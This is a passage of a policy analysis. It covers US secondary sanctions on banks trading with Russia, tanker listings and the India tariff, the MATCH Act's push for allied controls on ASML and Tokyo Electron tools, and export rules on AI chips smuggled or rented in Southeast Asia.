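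Hilgenstock considers the order one of the most effective measures against Russia and writes that the threat worked for almost two years without any enforcement. OFAC did sanction Keremet, a small Kyrgyz bank, in January 2025 for helping a Russian state bank evade sanctions, but it did not sanction the largest Chinese and Emirati banks.

### Smaller banks and higher prices

In May 2024 Russian companies began making direct arrangements with smaller Chinese banks. Regional banks with few dollar customers had little to lose, like Bank of Kunlun. The order therefore frightened the banks that Adeyemo considered mostly compliant, and the trade moved towards the kind of bank he had hoped to stop.

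Other traders hid the Russian customer. A company in Kazakhstan could buy goods from a Chinese factory and send them on to Russia, so that the factory's bank saw no Russian name. B4Ukraine, a group that campaigns for tougher sanctions, found that direct Russian imports from China and Hong Kong levelled off from 2023 while Chinese exports to Kazakhstan rose sharply.

Netting avoided cross-border payments by offsetting what Russian importers owed in China against what Chinese buyers owed Russian exporters. INSTEX had tried the same method but ran short of Iranian goods to sell in Europe. Russia sells China large amounts of oil, gas and coal, so its traders have far more yuan available for netting.

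Trade recovered within the year. *Chinese exports to Russia of High-Priority Goods are rising again*, an analyst's newsletter, put China's direct exports to Russia in September 2024 at a record $11.25 billion. Some of that came from exporters rushing to deliver cars before Russia raised import duties, but shipments of war-critical goods were also growing again after a summer dip.

Russia paid more for the goods it received. In *From sanctions to price surges*, a Bank of Finland study, Korhonen and Simola (2025) compared the prices of sanctioned and unsanctioned goods from China and Turkey before and after the invasion. Chinese prices for sanctioned goods rose by 87% for Russian buyers and by 9% for other buyers, according to Fortune (2025). Turkish sellers charged Russia 25–55% more than the price trend of their other exports would suggest. Between 2021 and 2024, the value of Chinese ball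 bearings sold to Russia rose by 76% while the quantity fell by 13%, so the average price about doubled.

Risinger and Hilgenstock report a much larger markup of around 300% in 2025, which means Russia paid about four times as much as China's other customers for war-critical goods. Their figure compares the prices that Russia and other customers paid, while the other study compares how much those prices rose from 2021. If Russia had already paid $15 in 2021 for a part that others bought for $10, price rises of 87% and 9% would bring the prices to about $28 and $10.90, a markup of 157%. The studies also cover different goods and years. Across all its suppliers, Russia's markup stayed below 50% for most of the war.

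The threat to banks probably did not cause these price rises. In November 2025 Hilgenstock thought the order had probably driven prices up dramatically, but eight months later the tracker he wrote with Risinger showed no immediate rise after December 2023. The Chinese markup had already doubled in 2023, when Russia began buying much more from China. Russia's dependence on one supplier explains the timing better. The clearest effect of the order was several months of disrupted payments.

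### Sanctions on oil tankers

The effects of American and European pressure are easier to compare for tankers, because many of the ships that Europe listed were not on the American list. By late October 2025 the EU had listed 526 tankers that carried Russian oil, Britain 519 and the United States 215, but only 152 were on all three lists. Hilgenstock reports that the American listings had the stronger effect, because a port, insurer or refinery that deals with a US-listed ship risks a penalty from OFAC. Complying was also easy, since a refinery could still buy Russian oil carried by an unlisted tanker.

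The EU has moved some way towards the practice it condemned in 1996. In June 2023 it gave itself the power to restrict exports to companies outside Russia that helped evade EU controls. In July 2025 it added a power to ban dealings with foreign banks that undermined its sanctions. It still says that secondary sanctions violate international law.

### A tariff on Indian goods

In August 2025 President Trump added a 25% tariff on many Indian goods because India was buying Russian oil. The tariff had the same aim as a secondary sanction, but it penalized Indian exports broadly instead of the companies that handled the oil.

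Hilgenstock cites estimates that India had saved at least $17 billion on Russian oil since early 2022, while the tariff could cost it more than $22 billion a year. The $22 billion figure overstates India's loss, because American importers would bear part of the tariff. India still appeared to refuse to stop buying the oil. The tariff reduced orders for Indian clothing makers, but refineries kept their discount on Russian oil and so had no reason of their own to stop.

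Refiners reacted more when the Treasury put Rosneft and Lukoil, Russia's two largest oil companies, on the SDN list that October. Reliance Industries, India's biggest private refiner, stopped taking Russian crude at its export refinery in Jamnagar, though an upcoming EU ban on fuel made from Russian oil gave it another reason. In February 2026 Trump removed the tariff as part of a trade deal and said India had agreed to stop buying Russian oil.

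The Iran war then cut off much of India's supply from the Gulf. Outlook India's *Iran War Oil Crisis Explained* (2026) links that year's record Indian and Chinese purchases of Russian oil to the crisis in the Strait of Hormuz and to an American sanctions waiver. Meanwhile, the House passed the Lindsey O. Graham Sanctioning Russia and Iran Act by 262 votes to 159. The act would let the president decide whether to impose tariffs of up to 100% on countries that buy significant amounts of Russian crude, according to FleetLeaks' *US Tariffs on Russian Crude Threaten India's Energy Security* (2026). The import figures below are from the data firm Kpler, as published in Prokerala's *India's Russian oil imports fall as refiners diversify sourcing* (2026).

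| Month in 2026 | Indian imports of Russian crude, barrels a day | The tariff threat |
|---|---|---|
| July | About 2.8 million | The Senate had not yet passed the bill |
| September | 1.87 million | Trump signed it on 18 September |
| October | 2.05 million | Trump waived the tariffs for India and four other countries |
| November | About 1.65 million | The waiver remained in place |

The fall between July and September suggests that the threat had some effect. Refiners began cutting back while the bill was still in Congress and replaced Russian crude with costlier oil from the United States, West Africa and South America (Hindustan Times, *Indian refiners de-risked in advance, Trump's Russia sanctions waiver a 'temporary' relief*, 2026). The threat was not the only reason to buy less, because Russian crude was also becoming more expensive (Rao, *India's imports of Russian crude dip in Sep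 amid price rise*, 2026).

Secretary of State Rubio defended the waiver by saying that countries like India had diversified voluntarily but could not change suppliers in a day (Hindustan Times, *‘India diversified imports, but hard to pivot in one day’*, 2026). Imports then fell by another fifth in November, after the immediate danger of a tariff had passed. Kpler attributed the fall to recovering supplies from Saudi Arabia and Iraq, smaller Russian discounts and high freight costs. Over the year, India's purchases followed the availability and price of Gulf oil more closely than American threats.

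Moscow could earn as much or more from smaller volumes. India spent a record €6.4 billion on Russian fossil fuels in October, although it imported about 27% less crude a day than in July, according to The Hitavada's *India’s Russian oil imports touch record EURO 6.4 bn in October* (2026). China, which had escaped the 2025 tariff, spent €10.7 billion. The Reliance refinery at Jamnagar was again the largest importer of Russian crude by sea.

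## Dutch and Japanese chipmaking machines, 2022 to 2026

BIS could stop TSMC from making chips for Huawei because every advanced chip factory needs American machines. These factories also need Dutch and Japanese machines, so if the United States stopped only its own toolmakers from supplying China, Chinese chipmakers could still buy some of the most important equipment from companies in those two allied countries. The United States first tried to close this gap by negotiation, then with a new version of the FDPR that exempted allies with similar controls. In December 2026 Congress was close to setting those allies a deadline.

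### The machines and their makers

A factory builds a chip in layers on a silicon wafer. For each layer, one machine deposits a thin film and another coats the film with a light-sensitive chemical. A lithography machine projects a circuit pattern onto the coating, and an etching machine cuts the pattern into the film. A wafer of advanced chips goes through dozens of these rounds, with inspections in between.

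| Step | Main makers outside China |
|---|---|
| Lithography | ASML (Netherlands), Nikon and Canon (Japan) |
| Coating and developing | Tokyo Electron (Japan) |
| Deposition | Applied Materials and Lam Research (US), Tokyo Electron, ASM International (Netherlands) |
| Etching | Lam Research, Applied Materials, Tokyo Electron |
| Inspection and measurement | KLA (US), Hitachi High-Tech and Lasertec (Japan) |

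The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only ASML makes EUV machines. The previous generation of machines uses deep ultraviolet (DUV) light. The most advanced DUV machines use immersion lithography, which puts a film of water between the lens and the wafer to print smaller features. ASML sells nearly all immersion machines and Nikon sells the rest.

A factory without EUV can print a fine pattern in several exposures on an immersion machine, though this takes longer and spoils more chips. SMIC is thought to have made the 7-nanometre processor in Huawei's Mate 60 this way. American officials therefore worry about immersion machines as well as EUV.

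ASML has important foreign suppliers. A subsidiary in San Diego makes its light sources, and the German companies Zeiss and Trumpf supply optics and lasers.

### The gap in the controls of October 2022

On 7 October 2022 BIS required licences to send American equipment to any Chinese factory that made advanced chips, such as processors of the 14- or 16-nanometre generation or better. It also barred "US persons", meaning American citizens, residents and companies, from helping those factories, even if their equipment was foreign. Lam and KLA soon pulled engineers out of YMTC, a Chinese maker of memory chips. ASML told its American staff to stop serving customers in China.

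BIS did not extend the FDPR to foreign chipmaking machines. ASML's immersion machines contained too little American content to exceed the de minimis rule's 25% limit, so its Dutch staff could keep selling and installing them. Tokyo Electron could likewise offer an etching machine to a factory that US controls had forced Lam to leave.

ASML's sales in China rose from about €2.9 billion in 2022 to €7.3 billion in 2023 and €10.2 billion in 2024. No American company makes lithography machines, so this was not backfilling in the ordinary sense of taking over an American rival's orders. ASML said it was delivering machines that Chinese customers had ordered earlier, when it was short of capacity. Many of the machines went to factories making ordinary chips, and American toolmakers could also supply those factories.

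American companies also did well in China during the same period. Applied Materials and Lam each earned more than 40% of their revenue there in early 2024. The House Select Committee on China found that Chinese buyers spent $38 billion with five large toolmakers, three of them American, in 2024, 66% more than in 2022. Chinese factories were probably stocking up on the American, Dutch and Japanese equipment they could still buy before the rules tightened again.

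### What The Hague and Tokyo agreed to control

The United States, the Netherlands and Japan reached an understanding in January 2023 but did not publish it. The Dutch government had blocked EUV exports to China since 2019 by declining to renew a licence, and ASML has never shipped an EUV machine there. The 2023 understanding covered less advanced equipment.

Japan began requiring licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment on 23 July 2023. The rule did not name China, but left it out of a group of about 40 trusted countries to which exports were much easier. The Dutch rule took effect on 1 September and covered ASML's newer immersion machines and some deposition equipment. ASML already had licences to keep shipping until the end of the year, but the Dutch government withdrew part of one before it expired.

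The Dutch rule left out two older immersion models, the 1970i and the 1980i, because their overlay, the error in aligning one exposure with the last, was larger than the rule covered. A larger error makes it harder, but not impossible, to split a pattern between exposures. In October 2023 BIS claimed authority over exports of these models to advanced Chinese factories, however little American content the machines had. It exempted countries that imposed their own controls on the models. The Netherlands did so in September 2024, and ASML then applied to the Dutch government instead of the US government for licences.

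Servicing was a larger gap. Immersion machines need spare parts, software updates and frequent adjustment, and the manufacturer's engineers know them best. The Dutch and Japanese rules covered exports of goods, software and technology but, unlike the American rules, did not ban helping advanced factories. ASML could therefore keep servicing machines of the kinds it could no longer sell, although it needed Dutch licences for some parts.

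The Netherlands and Japan also did not copy the US Entity List, so a Japanese company could still sell an uncontrolled tool to a Chinese factory that its American competitors could not supply.

### The December 2024 rules and the exempt countries

On 2 December 2024 BIS created two versions of the FDPR for chipmaking equipment. The first covers specified advanced machines going anywhere in China. The second covers a wider range of tools, including less advanced ones, when they are going to any of 16 companies that BIS had marked with a new footnote on the Entity List. These included several SMIC companies and factories that BIS linked to Huawei.

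Both versions can cover a machine simply because it contains a chip made with American technology, as almost every modern factory machine does. Suppose a South Korean company builds an etching machine to its own design from Korean parts, but adds a controller chip that TSMC made in Taiwan on American equipment. The whole machine can then fall under US jurisdiction.

BIS then exempted exports from 33 countries, including the Netherlands, Japan, Germany and Britain, but not those from South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore, Malaysia or Israel. American toolmakers have large factories in Singapore and Malaysia, so the rules also stopped them from using those factories to supply the listed companies.

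Suppose one of the 16 companies wants an etching machine and asks Lam's factory in Malaysia, a South Korean company and Tokyo Electron for quotes. Lam and the South Korean company need a US licence, which they are unlikely to get. Tokyo Electron doesn't need one, and it needs Japan's permission only if the model is on Japan's control list.

As with Russia, BIS offered allies control over their own exports in return for similar restrictions. But it accepted less from the Dutch and Japanese, who kept their exemption without banning sales to the 16 companies or the servicing of machines at advanced factories. The Netherlands did add more measuring and inspection equipment to its controls in April 2025. The exemption avoided a fight with the two governments whose cooperation mattered most, but it left their toolmakers freer than American ones.

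### What allied law allows

Governments used to agree on most export controls through the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 states that decides by consensus. Russia is a member and can block new controls, so the United States and its allies have had to act separately.

In the EU, a 2021 regulation sets a common list of dual-use goods, and national governments issue the licences. Article 9 lets a member state control unlisted goods for reasons of public security or human rights, and the Dutch government relied on it for the 2023 rule. Article 10 then lets other members require licences for the goods on the Dutch list. Servicing is harder to restrict because the regulation's article on technical assistance applies to work connected with weapons of mass destruction or certain military uses, and that connection would be difficult to show for each repair at a commercial chip factory. The Dutch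 government can still limit servicing by refusing licences for controlled parts and software, since engineers cannot do much without them.

Japan's Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act lets the government require licences for goods that could threaten international peace and security. Officials can add equipment to the controlled goods by ordinance, without a new law. Japan also publishes a list of foreign organisations that exporters should treat with caution, but the list mainly concerns weapons of mass destruction and is not a general ban on supplying a listed company.

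Both countries can therefore restrict exports of a type of machine fairly quickly, but would find it harder to cut off named companies or stop repairs. In 2023 Japan took 114 days to go from announcing its rule to enforcing it, and the Netherlands took 177. Both had spent months in talks with the United States before announcing their rules.

### The MATCH Act

In April 2026 members of both parties in Congress introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act, which would replace the open-ended exemption with a deadline. Michael Baumgartner, a Republican from Washington state, introduced the first version in the House on 2 April (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026).

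The bill covers any chipmaking machine or component over which the United States has or can claim jurisdiction, if China and the other target countries do not make a comparable product in high volume. A product falls under US jurisdiction if it has any American content or contains a chip presumed to have been made with American technology. The bill automatically covers every immersion lithography machine, "regardless of overlay or other performance characteristics", which would end the argument over the 1970i and 1980i.

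The ban on these machines would apply throughout China. A factory making simple chips for cars could no longer buy a new immersion machine, even if it had never tried to make a processor. The bill exempts existing foreign-owned factories, such as Samsung's memory-chip plant in Xi'an.

The rules for certain factories are even broader. They cover SMIC, Huawei, Hua Hong, YMTC and the memory maker CXMT, and their affiliates and joint-venture partners. They also cover every Chinese maker of chipmaking equipment, to keep Western parts out of the machines that might replace ASML's. Supplying these companies with nearly any item that can be brought under US rules would require a licence, which officials would have to refuse. The same would apply to servicing, which the bill defines to include remote troubleshooting, software updates and training. An engineer in the Netherlands would need a licence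 to advise SMIC by telephone on recalibrating a machine.

American officials would have to list the covered machines and factories within 60 days of the law's enactment. They would also have to start negotiating immediately with every ally that makes such equipment. After 150 days they would have to certify that all of these countries had adopted matching controls, or give Congress the names of those that had not. An ally could use different legal methods if they had "the same practical effect", so the Dutch government might satisfy the bill by refusing licences for parts instead of banning repairs.

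If an ally did not adopt matching controls in time, the Commerce and State departments would have to impose American controls on its exports. They could claim jurisdiction over the finished machine, as under the FDPR, or restrict what foreign companies do with essential American components. For example, BIS could let ASML buy light sources from San Diego only if it did not put them in machines for China.

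Officials could extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, if the defence and energy secretaries agreed and the ally was taking verifiable steps towards its own controls. Once an ally had matched the rules, officials could lift the American controls on its exports, but they would have to restore them within 60 days of finding that the ally had materially weakened its own controls. If the same timetable had applied to the 2023 rules, Japan would have met the deadline and the Netherlands would have needed the extension.

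Two Republican and two Democratic senators followed with the U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) on 13 April. A week later, Baumgartner proposed replacing his own bill with a softer version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026).

| Provision | House bill, 2 April | Senate bill, 13 April | House replacement, 20 April |
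|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for allies | 150 days | 150 days | 240 days |
| One-time extension | Up to 90 days | Up to 90 days | Up to 60 days |
| Licences to supply the covered factories | Refusal | Refusal | Presumption of refusal |
| Servicing in those factories | Licence, with refusal | Licence, with refusal | Licence |
| When China's own production can exempt a tool | High volume and comparable capability | Enough for 75% of the target countries' demand, and comparable capability | High volume and comparable capability |
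| Expiry | After five years | None | After five years |

Under the Senate bill, a Chinese tool has comparable capability only if advanced chipmakers outside the target countries would be just as willing to use it. This test is demanding because a Chinese machine could be good enough for SMIC long before TSMC would want it.

The bills also differ in what happens if the administration does nothing. Under the House bill, officials must impose controls on allied exports unless they certify that all the allies have complied. Under the Senate bill, they impose controls on a country only after certifying that diplomacy with it has failed and that more delay would harm national security. An administration that wanted to protect its relations with the Netherlands could skip that certification, although doing so would break the law. The Senate text also describes a negotiated agreement, with "positive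 incentives" for allies, as the best way to get matching controls.

The main provisions of the House replacement require only a licence for servicing. A later clause requires officials to certify that they review servicing applications under "the same standard", which could mean the presumption of refusal that applies to exports. The text also suggests restricting servicing through the provision on which BIS based its warning about Huawei's Ascend chips.

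### The bill's path into the defence act

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by 36 votes to 8 in April (Faisal, 2026, *Dutch PM to Press Trump on MATCH Act*). Its supporters then tried to attach it to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill. In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), a report republished by the Office of Senator Banks, said that a package of amendments to the Senate's version would include the bill and two others on AI chips. China denounced the plan as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

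The White House opposed the three bills in August, according to Semafor, while conservative groups such as Heritage Action pressed House leaders to keep them. By mid-October the full House had passed its defence bill, but the Senate's was still a committee text (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). Support for the three bills grew in November after an espionage controversy that involved the American chip designer Nvidia and had no direct connection with ASML.

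On 3 December Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, backed the measures for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) described his approval as the last one congressional leaders needed. Under the compromise, allies would still have 150 days to match the American controls, but companies such as ASML could apply for permission to service restricted machines in China instead of facing an outright ban. Both chambers still had to pass the combined defence bill. If the president signed it on 20 December, the 150 days would end on 19 May 2027.

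### The case for the bill

The bill's sponsors argue that China is exploiting differences between national rules, and that its factories need foreign machines and engineers to make AI chips. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill, calls these machines the most controllable chokepoint in China's AI supply chain. It says ending service could make Huawei's existing machines obsolete within a few years.

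American toolmakers have a commercial reason to want their foreign competitors to face the same rules. Chinese factories know that Washington can order Lam's engineers to leave, as it did in 2022, so they have a reason to choose Tokyo Electron from the start. If Japan imposed the same restrictions, Lam would no longer have this disadvantage.

But equal rules would not necessarily help American companies. The first House bill also requires the United States to stop its own toolmakers from selling the covered machines anywhere in China, so they would lose sales that are still legal. The House replacement protects them more. Under it, nothing in the act directs officials to adopt controls that allies do not match in practice, and officials may not use an extension in a way that harms American companies' technological lead over allied ones.

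### Dutch, European and Japanese objections

A Dutch foreign ministry spokesperson called extraterritorial measures "unacceptable between partners", according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*. The ministry mainly objected that each country should decide its own export rules. The trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, had lobbied against the US bill in Washington in June. On 26 November he told parliament that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" and that ASML might be unable to do any business in China, as Quell (2026) reported in *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales to China*.

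At a meeting of EU trade ministers four days later, Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Dutch. Maroš Šefčovič, the EU trade commissioner, said controls between allies must be "agreed, not imposed", according to Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026). He offered to coordinate more closely as equals and said Europe's controls were effective, with "no leakage".

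The sponsors mainly object to exports that European rules permit, such as ASML's legal exports of immersion machines to factories making ordinary chips. These exports are not leaks, so Šefčovič's answer does not address the complaint. His argument about who should decide is stronger, because the Dutch already restrict the same trade and say they are willing to discuss doing more. In 1982, the Europeans rejected the American order and did not want to stop the pipeline at all.

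Japan has more reason to fear Chinese retaliation. Bloomberg reported in September 2024 that Chinese officials had threatened Japan with economic reprisals if it further restricted the sale and servicing of chipmaking equipment. Toyota was privately worried that Beijing would cut off minerals that carmakers need.

The Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, planned to raise the bill with President Trump at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. According to Faisal, Jetten argued that lithography is one of the few technologies that both the United States and China depend on Europe for, and that a smaller ASML would not serve American interests either. Sjoerdsma said that if the bill passed, the Netherlands would formally ask Washington not to enforce it.

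Such a request is much weaker than the orders France and Britain gave their companies in 1982. It would leave *H*, ASML's expected penalty at home for complying, at zero. China might try to raise *H* by putting ASML on its malicious entity list under Decree 835. But threatening to close the Chinese market would put much less pressure on ASML once American law had stopped most of its business there. Beijing would need another form of pressure, such as withholding materials.

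The Netherlands has leverage of its own, because chip factories in the United States cannot expand without ASML's machines. Washington would hurt those factories if it cut ASML off from all American components. The bill avoids this problem by letting BIS restrict only the components for machines going to China. To retaliate in kind, the Dutch government would have to withhold machines from American customers, which could cost ASML more than losing its sales to China.

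ASML would also give up less than before. China made up nearly a third of its revenue in 2025, and the company expected about 20% in 2026. A fifth of sales would be about €9.4 billion a year at the pace of the third quarter of 2026, when ASML had record sales of €11.7 billion. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimates that up to $9 billion of sales are at risk. Demand from AI companies would offset some of the loss, though selling EUV machines to Taiwan cannot replace service contracts for old machines in Shanghai. Even so, ASML would almost certainly comply, since it could not keep making its machines without American parts.

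### Whether restrictions speed up Chinese machines

ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, said in October 2026 that limiting its sales would only push Chinese rivals to build their own tools faster. ASML has an interest in saying so, but some evidence supports the claim. Revenue at NAURA, China's largest maker of chipmaking equipment, grew from about 9.7 billion yuan in 2021 to 29.8 billion in 2024. Revenue at AMEC, which specialises in etching machines, grew from 3.1 billion to 9.1 billion. Chinese factories that could no longer rely on Lam or Applied Materials had good reason to test local machines and help improve them.

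Foreign lithography machines have been much harder to replace. China's main lithography company, Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE), was founded in 2002, and the government had made chipmaking tools a national research priority well before the American controls. Yet in September 2025 the Financial Times reported that SMIC was still only testing a Chinese immersion machine, made by the Shanghai company Yuliangsheng. Even if the test succeeded, it would take years to make the machine reliable and produce it in quantity.

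The EUV ban tests Dassen's argument over a longer period. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a secret project in Shenzhen had built a prototype EUV machine with the help of former ASML engineers. The machine could generate EUV light but had not made a working chip. The government wanted working chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. The ban very probably made the project more urgent. It also kept EUV machines out of Chinese factories for at least six years, while TSMC used them to make several generations of more advanced chips.

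Dassen's argument also depends on China working less hard on its own machines if ASML can keep selling there. But by late 2025, while ASML could still sell many machines to Chinese chipmakers, Beijing was reportedly telling them to use Chinese tools for at least half the equipment in new production lines. Further restrictions would therefore speed up a programme that China intends to pursue anyway. They would also remove ASML as a competitor to Chinese toolmakers, which might matter most in immersion lithography because Chinese factories still prefer ASML's machines.

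New sales may matter less than the machines China already has. The consultancy CTS estimates that Chinese factories hold 343 ASML immersion machines, according to Faisal. A machine that exposes 250 wafers an hour and runs 70% of the time would make about 126,000 exposures in a 30-day month. If a 7-nanometre wafer needs 35 immersion exposures, each machine can handle 3,600 wafers a month. Twenty-eight machines, 8% of the total, could then support about 100,000 wafers a month, the output of a large factory. Many of the others make ordinary chips, but China could reassign some if Beijing prioritised AI processors.

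On these assumptions, a ban on new immersion machines would do little to limit China's AI chips for years. A ban on servicing could have an effect much sooner, as the bill's supporters say, but how soon is uncertain. YMTC lost its American engineers in 2022, yet TechInsights found a more advanced YMTC memory chip on sale in 2023. YMTC could still get help from Japanese and Dutch suppliers, however, and no large Chinese chipmaker has yet had to manage without help from any of the three countries. Chinese engineers might also keep some immersion machines running by taking parts from others.

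The December compromise leaves this decision to BIS, which would review applications to service the machines. Refusing the applications would put the most pressure on SMIC and give it the strongest reason to help a Chinese company replace ASML. It could also interrupt the supply of ordinary chips to carmakers and appliance factories around the world. According to Faisal, some observers think Washington may still grant licences, because a major disruption of Chinese chip output could fuel global inflation.

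## AI chips and data centres in third countries, 2022 to 2026

Controls on chipmaking machines limit what Chinese factories can produce. Washington has also tried to limit the finished AI chips that Chinese companies can buy or use. Most of these chips come from Nvidia, which designs them in California and has them made by TSMC in Taiwan. But many of the companies Washington now has to watch are in Southeast Asia, where investors have built data centres quickly and, until November 2026, could generally buy the chips without an American licence.

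### The chip rule of October 2022

An Nvidia processor can go from Taiwan to a customer in Shanghai without entering the United States. On 7 October 2022 BIS claimed authority over such sales by creating the advanced computing version of the FDPR. The rule could cover Nvidia's chips because TSMC made them with American software and machines. It applied to those that met thresholds for processing power and for how fast they could exchange data with other chips. Sellers needed a licence to send these chips to China, which BIS would normally refuse.

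Nvidia responded by selling China a version of its A100 processor with a slower data link. BIS closed that loophole in October 2023 by judging chips mainly on their total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of trillions of operations a chip can do each second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's H100 does about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of about 15,800, above the main limit of 4,800. Nvidia then designed the H20 for China, with a TPP of about 2,400.

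The 2023 rules also required licences for exports to more than 40 other countries, and to any company with a Chinese parent, wherever it operated. Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil were not among those countries, so a Chinese company could get access to an H100 in two ways. A front company could buy the chip in Southeast Asia and resell it to China, which was illegal, or the Chinese company could rent it in a foreign data centre, which was generally legal.

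### Smuggled chips

In June 2025 the think tank CNAS estimated that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. The Financial Times reported a month later that at least $1 billion of banned Nvidia processors had reached China in about three months. At an assumed $25,000 a chip, the central CNAS estimate comes to $3.5 billion for the year. The newspaper's figure comes to about $4 billion at an annual rate, so the two are roughly consistent. Both rely on partial evidence because the people involved hide the trade.

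Prosecutors have described several of these operations.

| Date and place | What prosecutors alleged |
|---|---|
| February 2025, Singapore | Three men committed fraud over who would use servers worth about $390 million, which went on to Malaysia |
| November 2025, Florida | Four people sent 400 A100 chips to China through third countries and tried to send newer models |
| December 2025, Texas | A Houston company exported or tried to export at least $160 million of H100 and H200 chips |
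| March 2026, New York | Three people linked to the American server maker Super Micro helped divert servers to China through a Southeast Asian company that had bought about $2.5 billion of them |

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in May 2025 that there was no evidence of any AI chip diversion. The guilty pleas by the Houston company and its owner in the Texas case contradict his claim.

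The most politically damaging case concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that bought Nvidia chips. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) cites reports that an executive, Alice Huang, helped arrange $12 billion of deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia. *Jensen Huang is back for Nvidia—and for US national security* (Tatlow, 2026) says some of the chips reportedly went to unknown locations, probably including China. Megaspeed says it obeys American export controls.

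In October 2022 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, including some foreign-made chips produced with US technology. A year later it extended licence requirements to more countries, including Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, partly to stop China from obtaining chips through them. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have required licences for advanced chip exports worldwide, with exceptions for close allies, but BIS announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised chip sales to the Emirati firm G42 and the Saudi firm Humain on condition that they met security and reporting requirements.

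### Chips for rent

BIS advised in 2009, and again in 2014, that its export rules did not cover providing computing power over a network, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, a note by the law firm Wiley. BIS did not count the service as an export because neither the chip nor any controlled software moved to the customer. A Chinese company that could not import H100 chips could therefore rent thousands of them in Malaysia.

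The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2025 that four Chinese engineers had flown to Kuala Lumpur with suitcases of hard drives holding training data, and that their company had rented about 300 Nvidia servers to build an AI model. At the usual eight chips per server, that was about 2,400 chips. Larger companies had longer-term arrangements. *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026) cites a New York Times report that a firm called Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for the Chinese internet company Alibaba at a data centre in the Malaysian state of Johor.

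In one respect, renting chips harms American aims less than smuggling them, because the chips stay outside China and the data centre's operator can cut off the customer if the rules change. But the customer can keep any model it has already trained.

### National caps under the Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule on 15 January 2025, five days before it left office. The rule required a licence to export advanced AI chips to almost any country and sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen allies, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan, could import the chips with few limits. China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes could expect to be refused licences. The remaining countries, about 120, each had a cap through 2027 of 790 million TPP (total processing performance, a measure of computing power), or about 50,000 H100 chips.

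A country could roughly double its cap by signing an agreement with Washington on technology security. Small orders and large data centres built by approved companies did not count towards the cap. An approved American company had to keep at least half of its AI computing power in the United States and could place no more than 7% in any one middle-tier country.

The caps gave governments a reason to stop smuggling even if Washington never punished anyone. If a Malaysian front company bought 5,000 H100s and sent them to China, it would use up a tenth of Malaysia's basic allowance and leave fewer chips for legitimate Malaysian companies. BIS could also count chips as they left the manufacturer, without establishing who would eventually use them.

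But the rule restricted far more than the trade with China that worried US officials. It put Poland, Portugal and 15 other EU members in the middle tier while their neighbours were in the top tier. Nvidia objected that the rule would drive countries to Chinese suppliers. The company had an interest in making that argument, but it was plausible for a country that had reached its cap.

The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying. It bargained with individual governments instead, and reached a preliminary agreement that could let the United Arab Emirates import 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year. In November 2026 BIS formally rescinded the rule.

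### Licences and threats under the November 2026 rule

The replacement took effect on 19 November 2026 as an interim final rule, which applies while the public has 60 days to comment. It uses "Super Intelligence", or "SI", instead of "artificial intelligence", or "AI", because the presidential order *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* changed the official term.

It adds two licence requirements. One covers advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, countries from which BIS considers chips unusually likely to be diverted to China. Companies with an American parent are exempt if the seller reports the transaction. The other covers data centres anywhere that provide a large amount of computing power to companies headquartered in Macau, China or another country under an American arms embargo.

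In the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security also warns governments that the Commerce Department may lower the export status of a country that tolerates evasion, in addition to the import restrictions and new licence requirements mentioned earlier. The department may also put foreigners who take part in evasion on the Entity List or temporarily ban exports to them. The Commerce secretary can add to the five countries after consulting the secretary of state or the national security adviser.

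| | Diffusion Rule | November 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Countries facing new licence requirements | Nearly all, in three tiers | Five, plus data centres anywhere with large Chinese customers |
| National limit | About 50,000 H100s for each middle-tier country | None |
| Reason for a government to cooperate | A larger allowance | Fear of trade and export penalties |
| American companies abroad | Limits on the share of their computing power | Exempt from the five-country licence if sellers report |
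| Enforcement | None | From 19 November 2026 |

The new rule burdens fewer honest buyers, but Washington has to do more to make it work, because a smuggled chip no longer automatically reduces the number a country's honest buyers can purchase, as it did under a cap. The country now loses nothing unless American officials discover the smuggling and decide to penalise a friendly government.

### A Malaysian data centre with a Chinese customer

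Suppose a Malaysian-owned company in Johor rents 1,000 H100s to a Chinese AI developer. The November rule requires a licence if the chips rented to such a customer have an aggregate TPP above 12 million. These have 15.8 million, so the company needs a licence. If it was already serving the developer before the rule came out, it has until 17 February 2027 to get one or "face future export restrictions". BIS will decide on applications case by case.

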